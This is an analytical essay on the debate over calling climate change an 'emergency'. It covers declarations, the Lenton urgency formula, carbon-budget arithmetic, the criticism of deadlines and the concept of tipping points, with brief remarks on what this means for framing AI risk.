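# Critiques of climate emergency rhetoric and their lessons for framing AI risk

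## What does it mean to call climate change an emergency, and how did the practice spread?

A climate emergency declaration is a formal statement by a council, a parliament or another public body that climate change is an emergency. A council in the suburbs of Melbourne passed the first one in December 2016. Within four years more than a thousand jurisdictions had followed, The Guardian had adopted the term in its house style, and over 11,000 scientists had signed a declaration. Hardly any of the declarations gave a government new legal powers. Campaigners took up the word "emergency" because they thought ordinary climate language was too mild to move anyone. Their critics, many of whom also want strong climate policy, think the word does harm.

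Senator Bernie Sanders has called artificial intelligence (AI) a "national emergency," and critics have replied that he is crying wolf. About ten years earlier, climate campaigners also had to decide whether to use the word "emergency," and people who warn about AI can learn from their experience.

### Four meanings of one word

People use "emergency" for at least four things, and an objection to one of them is often no objection to another.

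The loosest way to call climate change an emergency is to use an emergency frame, which presents a problem as severe, urgent and in need of exceptional action. Greta Thunberg, the Swedish school striker, used one in 2019 when she asked people to act "as if the house is on fire". *Climate emergency and securitization politics* (Albert, 2022) opens with that line. Anyone can use such a frame, and doing so has no legal effect.

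On 17 May 2019 Katharine Viner, editor-in-chief of The Guardian, told her staff to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming", though she did not ban the old terms. Nieman Lab's *From climate change to climate emergency, crisis or breakdown* (2019) reports that she said she wanted to be precise and clear, and that "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle" compared with what scientists were describing. The same guidance also replaced "climate skeptic" with "climate science denier" and "biodiversity" with "wildlife".

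A public body can also declare a climate emergency symbolically. *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations* (Stacey, 2022) examines the declarations of 16 jurisdictions in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Legislatures and councils make most such declarations, sometimes alongside new legislation. The declarations do not let officials evacuate a town or take over private property. Stacey does not consider them mere rhetoric, however, because many lead to targets, plans and reporting duties. Campaigners also object to the label "symbolic", and Climate Emergency Declaration's *Four years of climate emergency declarations* criticises the "astonishing number" of news articles that use it.

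A legal state of emergency is different. The executive declares it, usually under an existing statute, in response to an event such as a wildfire. The declaration gives the executive emergency powers, which are legal powers to act outside ordinary procedure for a limited time. Legal scholars watch these declarations closely because they concentrate power in the executive, which courts have historically done little to restrain. In the extreme case, a declared emergency can justify what theorists call a state of exception, the suspension of normal law and politics.

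The line between a symbolic declaration and a legal one is not always clear. Governments share no definition of a climate emergency, as Quartz's *Climate emergency declarations cover 14 percent of the world population* points out, and the declaration is a legal step for some and a gesture for others. But the great majority of climate emergency declarations have little in common with a state of emergency beyond the word "emergency".

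### Framing and securitization

Two ideas from social science help explain the effect of calling climate change an emergency, and the simpler is framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as "selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient" to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame and what people should do. McHugh, Lemos and Morrison (2021) apply this definition to climate change in *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?* and write that risk was the dominant frame until recently. In their account, a risk lies in the future, and people can reduce their uncertainty by calculating the consequences of what they do now. A crisis, which they treat as a synonym for an emergency, is uncertain in the same way, but it is already happening and adds threat and urgency.

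People can move from one frame to the other without learning new facts. McHugh and her co-authors note that whether an ecosystem's collapse counts as a crisis depends on how people interpret it. Defenders of the emergency frame would answer that the facts did change, and that people belatedly changed their language to match.

Securitization, a concept from the study of security policy, is a stronger notion than emergency framing. Barry Buzan and his colleagues in the Copenhagen School argued in the 1990s that security is partly a matter of speech. A speaker describes a danger as a threat to the existence of something the audience values, such as a state or a people. If the audience accepts the claim, measures that would normally break the rules become acceptable; otherwise, the attempt fails. Describing something as an emergency may therefore lead to securitization, but it isn't enough on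 its own.

By the Copenhagen School's test, no one has securitized the climate, since no state has suspended routine democratic procedure to cut emissions faster. Some of the scholars Albert reviews find that test too rigid. Maria Trombetta sees climate policy as closer to risk management, which calculates and reduces a danger without promising to eliminate it. Angela Oels thinks much of the influence went from climate science to security planning, as planners borrowed climate scientists' models.

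Albert criticizes this literature for neglecting protesters. In the standard account, politicians, generals and intelligence agencies have the most power to get a claim of existential threat accepted. With climate, schoolchildren and street movements made the claim, and they made it against their governments. This matters for the argument about danger to democracy because, in most of the historical cases that worry people, the state declared the emergency.

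### From a book in 2008 to a court in 2025

The Australians David Spratt and Philip Sutton made an early case for treating climate change as an emergency in *Climate Code Red* (2008). Albert cites them for the view, now shared by most advocates, that keeping warming within safe limits requires transforming the economy well beyond carbon prices and subsidies. Spratt later wrote a widely cited guide for local governments, and Sutton started the list of emergency declarations from which most published counts derive.

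In May 2016 Australian campaigners launched a petition calling on every parliament and council in the country to declare a climate emergency. In the text, which is still on the campaign's website, Climate Emergency Declaration, they also called for zero emissions and the restoration of "a safe climate", and cited wartime economies as proof that nations can restructure quickly. They wrote that the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C was not safe.

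Darebin, in Melbourne's northern suburbs, was the first council to declare a climate emergency. Its *Climate emergency declaration and plan* dates the unanimous vote to 5 December 2016. The campaigners' history, CACE's *The genesis of the idea*, describes sustained lobbying by local groups and a chance meeting in a council car park that helped bring the motion before the new council at its first sitting.

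Little happened for more than a year. According to The Climate Mobilization's *The exponential growth of local Climate Emergency declarations* (2019), only two local governments in the United States and a few cities elsewhere had declared a climate emergency by early 2018. By 22 March 2019, 413 local governments had done so.

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC projected that the world could stay within that limit if emissions fell about 45 per cent below 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero by 2050. Stacey says the report, with its narrow window for action, helped propel the activism that followed. Pupils in many countries also began to strike from school. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, declared an emergency in December 2018. In April 2019 Extinction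 Rebellion, a British civil disobedience movement that had made a declaration one of its main demands, disrupted central London for eleven days.

National politicians responded within weeks. Scotland's First Minister declared a climate emergency at her party's conference on 28 April, and Wales followed the next day. On 1 May the House of Commons debated a motion from Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition. The motion, printed in Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), based the declaration on the IPCC's figure of a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2030. UK Parliament's *The most important issue of our time* (2019) records that Corbyn presented the debate as a chance to show the student protesters that politicians had heard them. The motion passed without a formal vote.

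The UK House of Commons motion had no legal force. The environment secretary, Michael Gove, accepted that there was an "emergency" but did not back Labour's demand to declare one, according to the BBC's *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency*. The Daily Star's *Britain's parliament declares climate change 'emergency'* adds that the motion used a procedure that governing parties usually ignore, and that policy did not change as a direct result. Campaigners in Scotland, Wales and England still disagree about which country declared an emergency first. The Guardian adopted its new vocabulary sixteen days after the Commons motion. Canada's House of Commons declared an emergency in June, and the European Parliament did so in November.

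Scientists also declared an emergency in the same month. *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency* (2019), by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, had 11,258 signatories from 153 countries and declared that the planet "is facing a climate emergency". It said that scientists have a moral obligation to warn humanity of any catastrophic threat and to "tell it like it is". It also argued that surface temperature alone is an inadequate measure of the problem, and presented forty years of "vital signs", from meat production and air travel to ocean acidity. It called for action on energy, short-lived pollutants, nature, food, the economy and population. Oxford Dictionaries made "climate emergency" its Word of the Year for 2019, after use of the term rose 10,796 per cent from the year before.

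The published counts show how the movement grew and then levelled off.

| Date | Declaring jurisdictions | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 413 (local governments only) | not given | The Climate Mobilization |
| May 2020 | 1,488 | 30 | McHugh and colleagues |
| August 2022 | 2,252 | 39 | Albert |
| July 2026 | 2,366 | 40 | Climate Emergency Declaration |

The latest figure includes 18 national governments and the European Union. It rose by only 114 in almost four years, compared with 764 in the previous 27 months. The campaigners noticed the slowdown, and Climate Emergency Declaration's *analysis of the graphs* suggests that language may explain part of it, since the graphs show only declarations reported to the list. The councils of Durham and Kent in England and Mornington Peninsula in Australia rescinded their declarations in 2025.

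These totals need some care because activists compile them. The campaign Climate Emergency Declaration says it counts only "binding" motions and therefore leaves the Commons vote out of its local tally, yet it includes the Commons in its list of national declarations. In *UK: Political party 'declares war' on climate emergency declarations*, the same campaign describes the declarations as "typically non-binding resolutions", so "binding" probably means little more than that a council passed the motion. The "over 1 billion citizens" the campaign mentions are the people who live in places that have declared an emergency, whether or not they support the declaration.

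The most recent landmark came from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, after Chile and Colombia asked it what states owe people in a climate emergency. *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) defines such an emergency as a situation in which states must act quickly, the harm is grave, and the remedies are complex, and it concludes that the present situation is one. The judges adopted the opinion on 29 May, and AIDA's *Opinión Consultiva 32* reports that it was released on 3 July.

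This finding fits none of the four meanings neatly. It is a legal conclusion, so it is more than a gesture, but it gives governments no exceptional powers. The judges reasoned instead that the emergency requires states to act with "enhanced due diligence", which includes strict respect for public participation, access to information and access to justice.

### What proponents hope for and what critics fear

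Proponents want the word to change how governments and the public respond to climate change. Spratt wrote that the campaign aimed to accelerate "sustained and meaningful action by all levels of government", both in cutting emissions and in protecting people from damage that is already unavoidable. Margaret Klein Salamon, a co-founder of The Climate Mobilization, speaks of "emergency mode", a state of mind in which people feel the danger and accept rapid, far-reaching change. Many scientists add the argument from honesty that Ripple and his co-authors made. Stacey takes a hopeful reading of the word from the geographer Ben Anderson, in which people call something an emergency when they think action can still make a difference.

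Critics fear that emergency rhetoric will encourage fatalism, the belief that action can no longer change the outcome. They also fear that talk of a few remaining years will tie policy to short deadlines and discredit the people who set them once the dates have passed. In *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, the geographer Mike Hulme worries most about other problems being crowded out. He argues that people and institutions have a limited capacity for concern, and that an emergency that reduces policy to net-zero dates will push aside inequality, antimicrobial resistance and new technologies, including AI. He also fears an authoritarian temptation, because governments have used war, insurrection and terrorism to justify states of exception, and a single overriding goal suits centralized command better than democratic bargaining.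 And he doubts that anyone could call off a climate emergency, since only meeting carbon targets decades away would justify doing so. Councils in Durham, Kent and Mornington Peninsula nevertheless rescinded their declarations in 2025 without having met the targets. A new party had won control in Durham and Kent, while the argument in Mornington Peninsula was about money.

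## Can a problem that lasts for decades be an emergency?

People usually reserve "emergency" for something sudden and short, such as a house fire or a flood, and they expect life to return to normal afterwards. Climate change has been building for more than a century and will outlast everyone now alive. Some critics therefore think "emergency" is the wrong word for climate change, however bad the damage turns out to be.

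Mike Hulme makes this objection in a May 2019 essay. Declaring an emergency, he writes, implies that "time-limited radical and decisive action" could end it. He does not think any action could end climate change, which he describes as "a new condition of human existence" that grew out of human expansion, Western imperialism and technology. People have to live with such a condition and manage it. Seven months earlier, in *Against climate emergency*, Hulme had written that "it is never too late to do the right thing" and set out what managing climate change might involve: faster innovation (including in nuclear energy), stricter standards for local air quality, and major investments in female literacy.

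The weakest part of this objection is the claim that an emergency must be sudden. A famine can take months to develop and is still called an emergency. An emergency can also last for years, as the Second World War did for six. But the war ended, and a climate emergency has no comparable end in sight. The Australian campaigners who launched the 2016 petition named an end point, the restoration of "a safe climate", but reaching it would take decades at least.

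The law has good reason to require that emergencies be temporary, because emergency powers that never lapse become a normal part of government. But climate emergency declarations rarely confer such powers, and the Inter-American Court's definition of a climate emergency does not depend on how long the situation lasts.

### How much time is left to act

Defenders of the word "emergency" can accept that climate change will last for decades and still deny that this makes it less urgent. In their view, urgency depends on how long people have left to act, which can be a short time even when the harm is far away. Suppose engineers find that a dam will fail in ten years and that a replacement will take twelve years to build. The people in the valley below are in no danger this year or next, but their council is already two years late and falls further behind with every month of debate.

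A professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin-Madison made this argument against Hulme in *Climate Emergency Hazard*, a pair of replies published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2020. Carbon-intensive infrastructure lasts for decades, as does the carbon it puts into the atmosphere, and a coal plant that opens this year may still be running in the 2050s. The professor conceded that people tend to exaggerate the future consequences, but called climate change an emergency mainly because the world had moved so slowly over the previous thirty years. After another thirty years like those, governments in 2050 would have to decide during a crisis how to resettle millions of refugees and how much sunlight to block. If that is right, gradual policy only postpones the emergency politics that Hulme wants to avoid.

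### A formula for urgency

In November 2019 seven researchers put the same thought into a formula. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, a comment article in Nature, define an emergency (E) as risk (R) multiplied by urgency (U):

E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

Insurers define risk as the probability of a bad outcome (p) multiplied by the damage it would do (D). Urgency is the time people need to react to an alert (τ) divided by the time left to avoid the outcome (T). If τ / T is greater than 1, people need more time than they have, and "we have lost control". For the dam, τ is twelve years and T is ten, so τ / T is 1.2.

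The formula has no term for how suddenly a problem began or how long it will last, and T can run out long before the damage occurs. The Greenland ice sheet would take thousands of years to melt, but Lenton and colleagues warn that it could be doomed at 1.5°C of warming, which the world could reach as soon as 2030.

They apply the formula to tipping points, levels beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, often in ways that are hard to reverse. They argue that the world needs "30 years at best" to reach net zero emissions, while the time left to prevent tipping may already have shrunk towards zero. People might therefore have lost control of whether tipping happens, but they could still influence how fast the damage builds up. For example, several metres of sea-level rise might take 10,000 years at 1.5°C of warming but less than 1,000 years above 2°C.

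Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, one of the seven, said in a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) that the formula was for "fathoming how far we have gone down the road to disaster". Campaigners were pleased. Spratt (2019), in *Leading climate researchers*, pointed out that he and Philip Sutton had used the language of emergency almost twelve years earlier. Counting from their book, climate change has now been called an emergency for eighteen years, and a critic like Hulme could fairly ask how much longer the word can be used credibly.

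The formula is less exact than it looks. Lenton and colleagues give no numbers for p or D, so they never calculate E, and they don't say how high E must be to count as an emergency. They write that both risk and urgency must be high, but a product can be large when only one of its factors is. As T approaches zero, E grows without limit even for a trivial risk, such as missing a bus. E also keeps rising after people have lost control, when most of us would call the situation a disaster rather than an emergency. The ratio τ / T is more useful, because anyone can estimate it for a particular goal.

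### What the carbon budget implies

One way to estimate T, in years, is to divide the remaining carbon budget by yearly emissions. The budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) people can still emit before warming reaches a given limit. This is not quite what Lenton and colleagues mean by T, because governments chose the limits of 1.5°C and 2°C, and tipping points need not lie at either.

The Global Carbon Project's latest annual audit, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes and this year's emissions at 43.3 billion. At that rate the budget will last about three and a half years, which is T. If reaching net zero takes 30 years, τ / T is 8.7. In 2019 Lenton and colleagues used a budget of about 500 billion tonnes and emissions of just over 40 billion a year, which gives a ratio of about 2.4. The ratio has more than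 tripled in seven years without any sudden event.

In the previous edition, the Global Carbon Project also estimated that from January 2026 people could emit 525 billion tonnes before warming reached 1.7°C and 1,055 billion before it reached 2°C. At this year's rate of emissions, T for 2°C is about 24 years, which is less than 30, so the formula seems to imply that warming cannot be kept even to 2°C.

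This conclusion is wrong, because the division assumes that people go on emitting at today's rate until the budget is gone, whereas a world on its way to net zero emits less every year. A straight-line decline to zero in effect doubles T. If emissions fell this way from 43.3 billion tonnes a year to zero over 30 years, the total would be half of 30 × 43.3, or about 650 billion tonnes. That is about 400 billion tonnes less than the budget for 2°C, but about 125 billion more than the budget for 1.7°C and 500 billion more than the budget for 1.5°C.

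| Warming limit | Budget (billion tonnes of CO2) | T at constant emissions | τ / T | T with a straight-line decline | τ / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 3.5 years | 8.7 | 6.9 years | 4.3 |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 12.1 years | 2.5 | 24.2 years | 1.2 |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 24.4 years | 1.2 | 48.7 years | 0.6 |

(Here τ is 30 years throughout. The budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C are a year older than the one for 1.5°C, but subtracting a year's emissions from them changes none of the verdicts.)

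So whether the world has lost control depends on the target. For 1.5°C it almost certainly has, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach of that limit "inevitable". A straight-line decline to net zero would have to finish within seven years to meet that target, so even if the whole world could get there in ten, that would be too slow.

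There is still time to limit warming to 2°C. If emissions stayed at their present level, the spare 400 billion tonnes would last about nine years, after which a 30-year decline would no longer fit within the carbon budget. Global emissions have not begun to decline. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports preliminary projections that fossil emissions will fall slightly, mostly because of an oil shock, but that emissions from land use will rise by more, putting the total on course for a record. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies.

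### What the formula leaves out

Estimates of the remaining carbon budget are uncertain. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, but only 30 billion for an 83 per cent chance. At emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the larger budget lasts about three years and the smaller one less than nine months. T therefore depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. It also changes when scientists revise their estimates. The 130 billion figure stayed the same after a year of emissions because a reassessment found that human-induced warming had risen less than expected.

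The values of p and D are even harder to estimate. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that some scientists consider a global tipping point highly speculative, but reply that any serious risk assessment must consider a harm so large and irreversible. That seems to me a good reason to include a global tipping point in the assessment, but it doesn't establish how likely one is.

Their formula also uses p × D, the expected loss on which cost–benefit analysis rests, yet they write that no amount of such analysis will help against an existential threat. Hulme objects that climate science gives a range of possible futures, and that predicting catastrophe with certainty is as false as predicting mild warming. A single value for the probability p hides that range. The difficulty would be greater for AI, which has no equivalent of a carbon budget from which to work out T, the time left to act.

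The formula also treats the bad outcome as all-or-nothing. Much of the damage from climate change is gradual, and Climate Action Tracker stresses that every increment of warming above 1.5°C makes the consequences worse, so there is still a great deal to lose after the limit is missed. Hulme's remark that it is never too late holds for this gradual harm, but not for a threshold already crossed. The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of harm in mind.

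Someone also has to choose the formula's values. The 30-year figure for τ depends on what societies will accept as well as on engineering, and campaigners for wartime mobilization would put it lower. D depends on whose losses count. In the other reply to Hulme printed in Issues in Science and Technology, a contributor from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, observed that poor and marginalized people face many other risks, perhaps equally significant, and are not always able to single out climate change. Such people could accept every number in the formula and still have more pressing emergencies.

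### A long emergency

Some of the disagreement goes away if climate change is a "long emergency", a problem that lasts for decades but involves decisions that cannot wait, just as a patient with a chronic disease may need an operation this week. Hulme would then be right about how long the problem lasts, and his critics about how soon some decisions must be made. The figures for 2°C fit this description, since the decline in emissions would take 30 years but has to start within about nine years.

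A long emergency can have a distant end point. Climate Action Tracker wants governments to limit the size and duration of the overshoot, and to bring warming back down to around 1.2–1.3°C by 2100. Emergency powers that lasted until then would no longer be exceptional. The Inter-American Court's demand for greater diligence within ordinary law and declarations that lead to plans and regular reports are better suited to such a long period.

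Keeping up the effort may be the harder problem. The Wisconsin professor found it difficult to imagine the world focusing exclusively on emissions for decades, because recessions, wars and health scares would keep diverting attention. The professor was answering Hulme's fear that climate change would push other concerns aside, but the same point is a reason to doubt that a declaration can keep governments committed for thirty years.

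### A target 24 years away

In September 2026 Leon Gibbs, a local councillor in England, made a more practical version of the objection. North Northamptonshire Council, controlled by the right-wing party Reform UK, was about to vote on scrapping the climate emergency declaration it had made in 2021 under the Conservatives. Gibbs, a Reform councillor who seconded the motion, said his party did not believe in declaring an emergency "while simultaneously working towards a target 24 years away". Barber (2026) reported his remarks in *Reform council proposes scrapping climate emergency declaration* for Left Foot Forward, a progressive news site.

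In the formula, a distant target makes the situation more urgent. If the response really needs 24 years, then τ is 24, and urgency rises with τ. If the whole world kept to the council's timetable and cut emissions in a straight line to zero by 2050, it would emit about 520 billion tonnes. That only just fits the budget for 1.7°C and is more than three times the budget for 1.5°C. Emissions would have to fall every year, starting now, by about 4 per cent of today's level.

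Gibbs has a better case if he means that the council's actions do not match its words. The formula concerns how long a response needs, and a council may choose to take longer. North Northamptonshire originally aimed to be carbon neutral by 2030, and a council that believes it faces an emergency should be able to explain why it has given itself another twenty years. But Reform's own executive made that change in 2025, moving the target to the national date of 2050, as Ben Williams, deputy leader of the council's Green group, pointed out. The council could fix the mismatch by dropping the declaration, as Gibbs proposed, or by bringing the target forward again.

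## Do deadlines and tipping points mislead, and is "every fraction of a degree matters" better?

The year 2030, North Northamptonshire's original target, became famous in October 2018, when the IPCC published its special report on 1.5°C of warming. The Guardian reported in its headline that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, and the slogan "12 years to save the planet" soon followed. Claiming that a fixed number of years remains in which to act is called deadline framing, or "deadline-ism" by its critics.

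The IPCC had set no such deadline. It had published two findings involving 2030, and experts disagree about which one led to the slogan. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces it to an estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C. The IPCC expected this to happen between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate, which was 12 to 34 years after the report, and only the 12 made it into the slogan. Piers Forster, a climate scientist at Leeds, said in a fact-check carried by CEDMO, a Central European network that studies disinformation, that the date came instead from the finding about cutting emissions by about half by 2030, which the Commons motion later cited.

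Neither finding supports the slogan. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the IPCC report, explained why in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). By his best estimate, the world had warmed by just over 1°C and was warming by a little more than 0.2°C a decade, so it would reach 1.5°C around 2040. It would reach 1.5°C by 2030 only if it had already warmed by 1.2°C and was warming by 0.25°C a decade, which was possible but not the best estimate. Even then, Allen wrote, another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers striking in 2019, and he wondered what they would think when 2030 came.

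The finding about emissions doesn't mean anyone has 12 years to act either. Emissions cannot halve by 2030 unless they start falling well before then, so Allen and Forster both took the finding as a reason to act at once.

People made the same mistake in 2022, when the IPCC wrote that emissions should peak "at the latest before 2025". According to The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change*, many readers thought this allowed three more years of growth, and the scientists had to explain that emissions needed to fall immediately. Most politicians seem not to know the date. In autumn 2023 researchers asked 100 British MPs by when emissions had to peak. The Tyndall Centre, a climate research group, reports that fewer than 15 per cent chose 2025 and more than 30 per cent chose 2040 or later. Over 7,200 members of the public in Britain, Canada, Chile and Germany did about as badly.

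### The case against deadlines

Asayama and four co-authors, including Mike Hulme, describe how the deadline came about. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Over the next two decades they came to express this as a limit of 2°C, and later added 1.5°C. Scientists then converted the limit into a carbon budget, and the budget into the number of years before it runs out. Each conversion made the danger easier to picture, but a countdown clock makes the political judgement of how much harm is too much look like a measurement.

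The clocks also look far more exact than they are. In February 2021, *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) described one that gave the world 6 years, 333 days, 18 hours, 52 minutes and 25 seconds. Later that year, the IPCC estimated that people could emit about 460 billion tonnes of CO2 before committing the world to 1.5°C, which the Bangkok Tribune equates to 11.5 years of emissions. The two figures are more than four years apart. Different odds of staying below the limit may explain some of that gap, but the clock shows seconds for effect rather than accuracy.

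Asayama and colleagues also expect a tight deadline to tempt governments into moving it. One way is to let warming overshoot 1.5°C and call the target met if the temperature comes back down later. Two years after their paper, a draft decision at the Glasgow climate summit referred to limiting warming to "1.5 °C by 2100", which would allow any amount of overshoot before then. Allen publicly objected to this wording in *“1.5 °C by 2100” in the draft decision text* (2021).

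The other way to move the deadline is solar geoengineering, reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere. This could stop warming quickly while emissions continued. Asayama and colleagues compare it to a loan of time that people can repay only by removing vast amounts of CO2 from the air. If the loan is never repaid, the deadline has to be extended forever. They cite psychological research finding that people short of time or money tend to borrow too much.

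That research is only indirect evidence of how governments behave, and slow policy could also lead to geoengineering, as the Wisconsin professor warned. Geoengineering will tempt any government that has fallen far behind, with or without a deadline.

The best-known objection is the cry-wolf effect. Most of the damage from climate change is likely to come slowly and unevenly, but a deadline suggests that it will come suddenly. When the date passes without a sudden catastrophe, people may stop believing climate scientists. Asayama and colleagues add that deadlines mostly appeal to people who are already worried and may alienate the rest. They urge the IPCC to publicly challenge the 2030 deadline.

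Allen's essay suggests that scientists hesitated to do so because opponents of climate policy seize on any criticism of an environmental slogan to dismiss the whole problem. In February 2021 John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, subtracted three years from the twelve-year deadline and said that nine were left. The Washington Post used Allen's essay to correct him, and the conservative blog Hot Air (2021) promptly used the correction against Kerry.

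### A deadline that expired in 2020

In 2017 Christiana Figueres, the former UN climate chief who oversaw the Paris Agreement, published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in Nature. Her co-authors included Johan Rockström and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who both later helped write the comment that proposed the formula for urgency. Figueres and her co-authors warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" unless emissions began to fall by 2020, and set targets for that year in six areas.

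In *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020), the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds checked the targets after the three years were up. Emissions had fallen, but only because of the pandemic, and they were already rebounding. He found that the world had met none of the specific targets he could get data for.

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
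| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | under 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| Over $810 billion a year in green bonds | about $255 billion (2019) |

Reynolds thinks missed deadlines do harm by making supporters despair and giving opponents a line of attack. There is plenty of evidence that opponents use missed deadlines this way. On the day the IPCC published its 2018 report, The Spectator, a conservative British magazine, jokingly congratulated its readers on having 12 years left. The environmental charity WWF had set a five-year deadline in 2007, the International Energy Agency another five-year deadline in 2011, and Figueres a three-year deadline in 2017. But a writer who is already hostile will find something to attack anyway,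 and a joke in The Spectator doesn't show whether expired deadlines change the minds of people who were undecided.

The 2017 warning was partly right. Figueres and her co-authors predicted that a goal would become unreachable if emissions did not fall, not that a catastrophe would happen in 2020. The 1.5°C goal is now out of reach, though the 2°C goal is not yet. But a headline about "three years" can easily suggest a date for the end of the world rather than a date for losing a target.

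### What happened at 1.5°C

2024 was the first calendar year in which average warming exceeded 1.5°C. The Paris limit applies to warming averaged over decades, so one hot year does not breach it. Allen had addressed an even higher figure in his lecture *Why 1.5° C Matters* (2023), given two months after warming came close to 1.9°C in September 2023.

When warming passed 1.5°C, the damage kept growing as it had just below that level, with no sudden jump. Allen had predicted this, writing in 2019 that the IPCC does not claim that "climate dragons" lie beyond 1.5°C. IPCC scientists had also begun to prepare the public for missing the limit. E&E News' *What the IPCC really says about 1.5 C* describes how they used their 2023 report to shift attention from the target to the value of preventing every fraction of a degree of warming.

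It is still unclear whether climate scientists have lost any credibility because warming passed 1.5°C uneventfully. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) suggest in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that this may happen, but they present it as a hypothesis to test, and the false-alarm studies they cite are about weather warnings. People who name a year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, similarly risk losing credibility if that year passes without it.

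### Real thresholds and the trouble with naming them

Some parts of the climate system probably have thresholds. The surface of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, is cold partly because it is high. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, which lowers it further. Beyond a certain amount of warming, this process keeps going by itself. *Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) points out that cooling the planet to just below the threshold would not bring the ice back, because an ice sheet needs a much colder climate to regrow than to survive.

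Kopp and colleagues don't deny this, but they object to using "tipping point" for so many different things. In popular use, a tipping point is both abrupt and self-sustaining. The loss of an ice sheet sustains itself but can take millennia. Arctic summer sea ice, once the standard example, seems to shrink roughly in step with warming and could recover. Other researchers have applied the term to electric cars, migration and food waste.

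Even where the term "tipping point" fits, nobody can say how much warming would trigger it. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep northern Europe mild. A recent review put the threshold for its collapse between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. In some climate models, the AMOC collapses in one run but not in another with the same emissions, so there may be no single threshold.

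Kopp and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes tipping points a poor basis for policy. They ask what anyone would do differently if they knew that a tipping point was close. Coastal planners already allow for rapid loss of ice sheets. For most other proposed tipping points, the only options are geoengineering and cutting emissions faster, which governments should do anyway.

They also criticize the belief that 1.5°C is itself a tipping point, which was common among participants in the 2017 climate negotiations. A much-cited 2022 review with "Exceeding 1.5 °C" in its title found nothing physically special about that number and concluded that the world may already have crossed five tipping-point thresholds.

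Tim Lenton, who led the 2019 comment on tipping points, replied in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire* that tipping points are real and that Kopp and colleagues misrepresent the field. More than 200 researchers had contributed to a 2023 report on tipping points and thought the danger called for an urgent response.

The tipping-point researchers Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) argue in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* that crossing a threshold does not immediately commit a system to tipping. The length of the overshoot matters, and a short one may avoid the lasting harm that a long one would cause. This makes the cliff a poor image even for a real threshold, but it also gives governments a new reason to hurry after they have missed a target.

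The strongest reason to keep talking about thresholds is that crossing them can do harm even if we don't know where they are. Kopp and colleagues are right that a government warned about the AMOC should do what it should already be doing. But the warning can affect how much the government is willing to spend, just as the chance of a fire affects how much people pay for insurance.

Believing in tipping points is compatible with believing that every fraction of a degree matters, because when we don't know where a threshold lies, any further warming could cross it. If, for illustration, the AMOC's threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.4°C and 8.0°C, each tenth of a degree in that range would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it.

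### What the experiments found

Critics predicted that deadlines would make people give up. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested this with more than 1,000 people from an online panel, as described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action. Another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing.

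People who read about the deadline thought climate change was more severe than the control group did, and were more likely to want the government to prioritize it. They also felt more able to do something about it, both individually and together. The refutation increased this sense of ability too, but did not significantly increase support for political action.

This is good evidence against the idea that a deadline makes people despair immediately. It is weaker evidence that deadlines work better than refutations, because the reported results compare each article with no article, and two similar effects can produce one significant result and one non-significant one. The deadline was also still years away when people read about it, and any cry-wolf effect would come after 2030.

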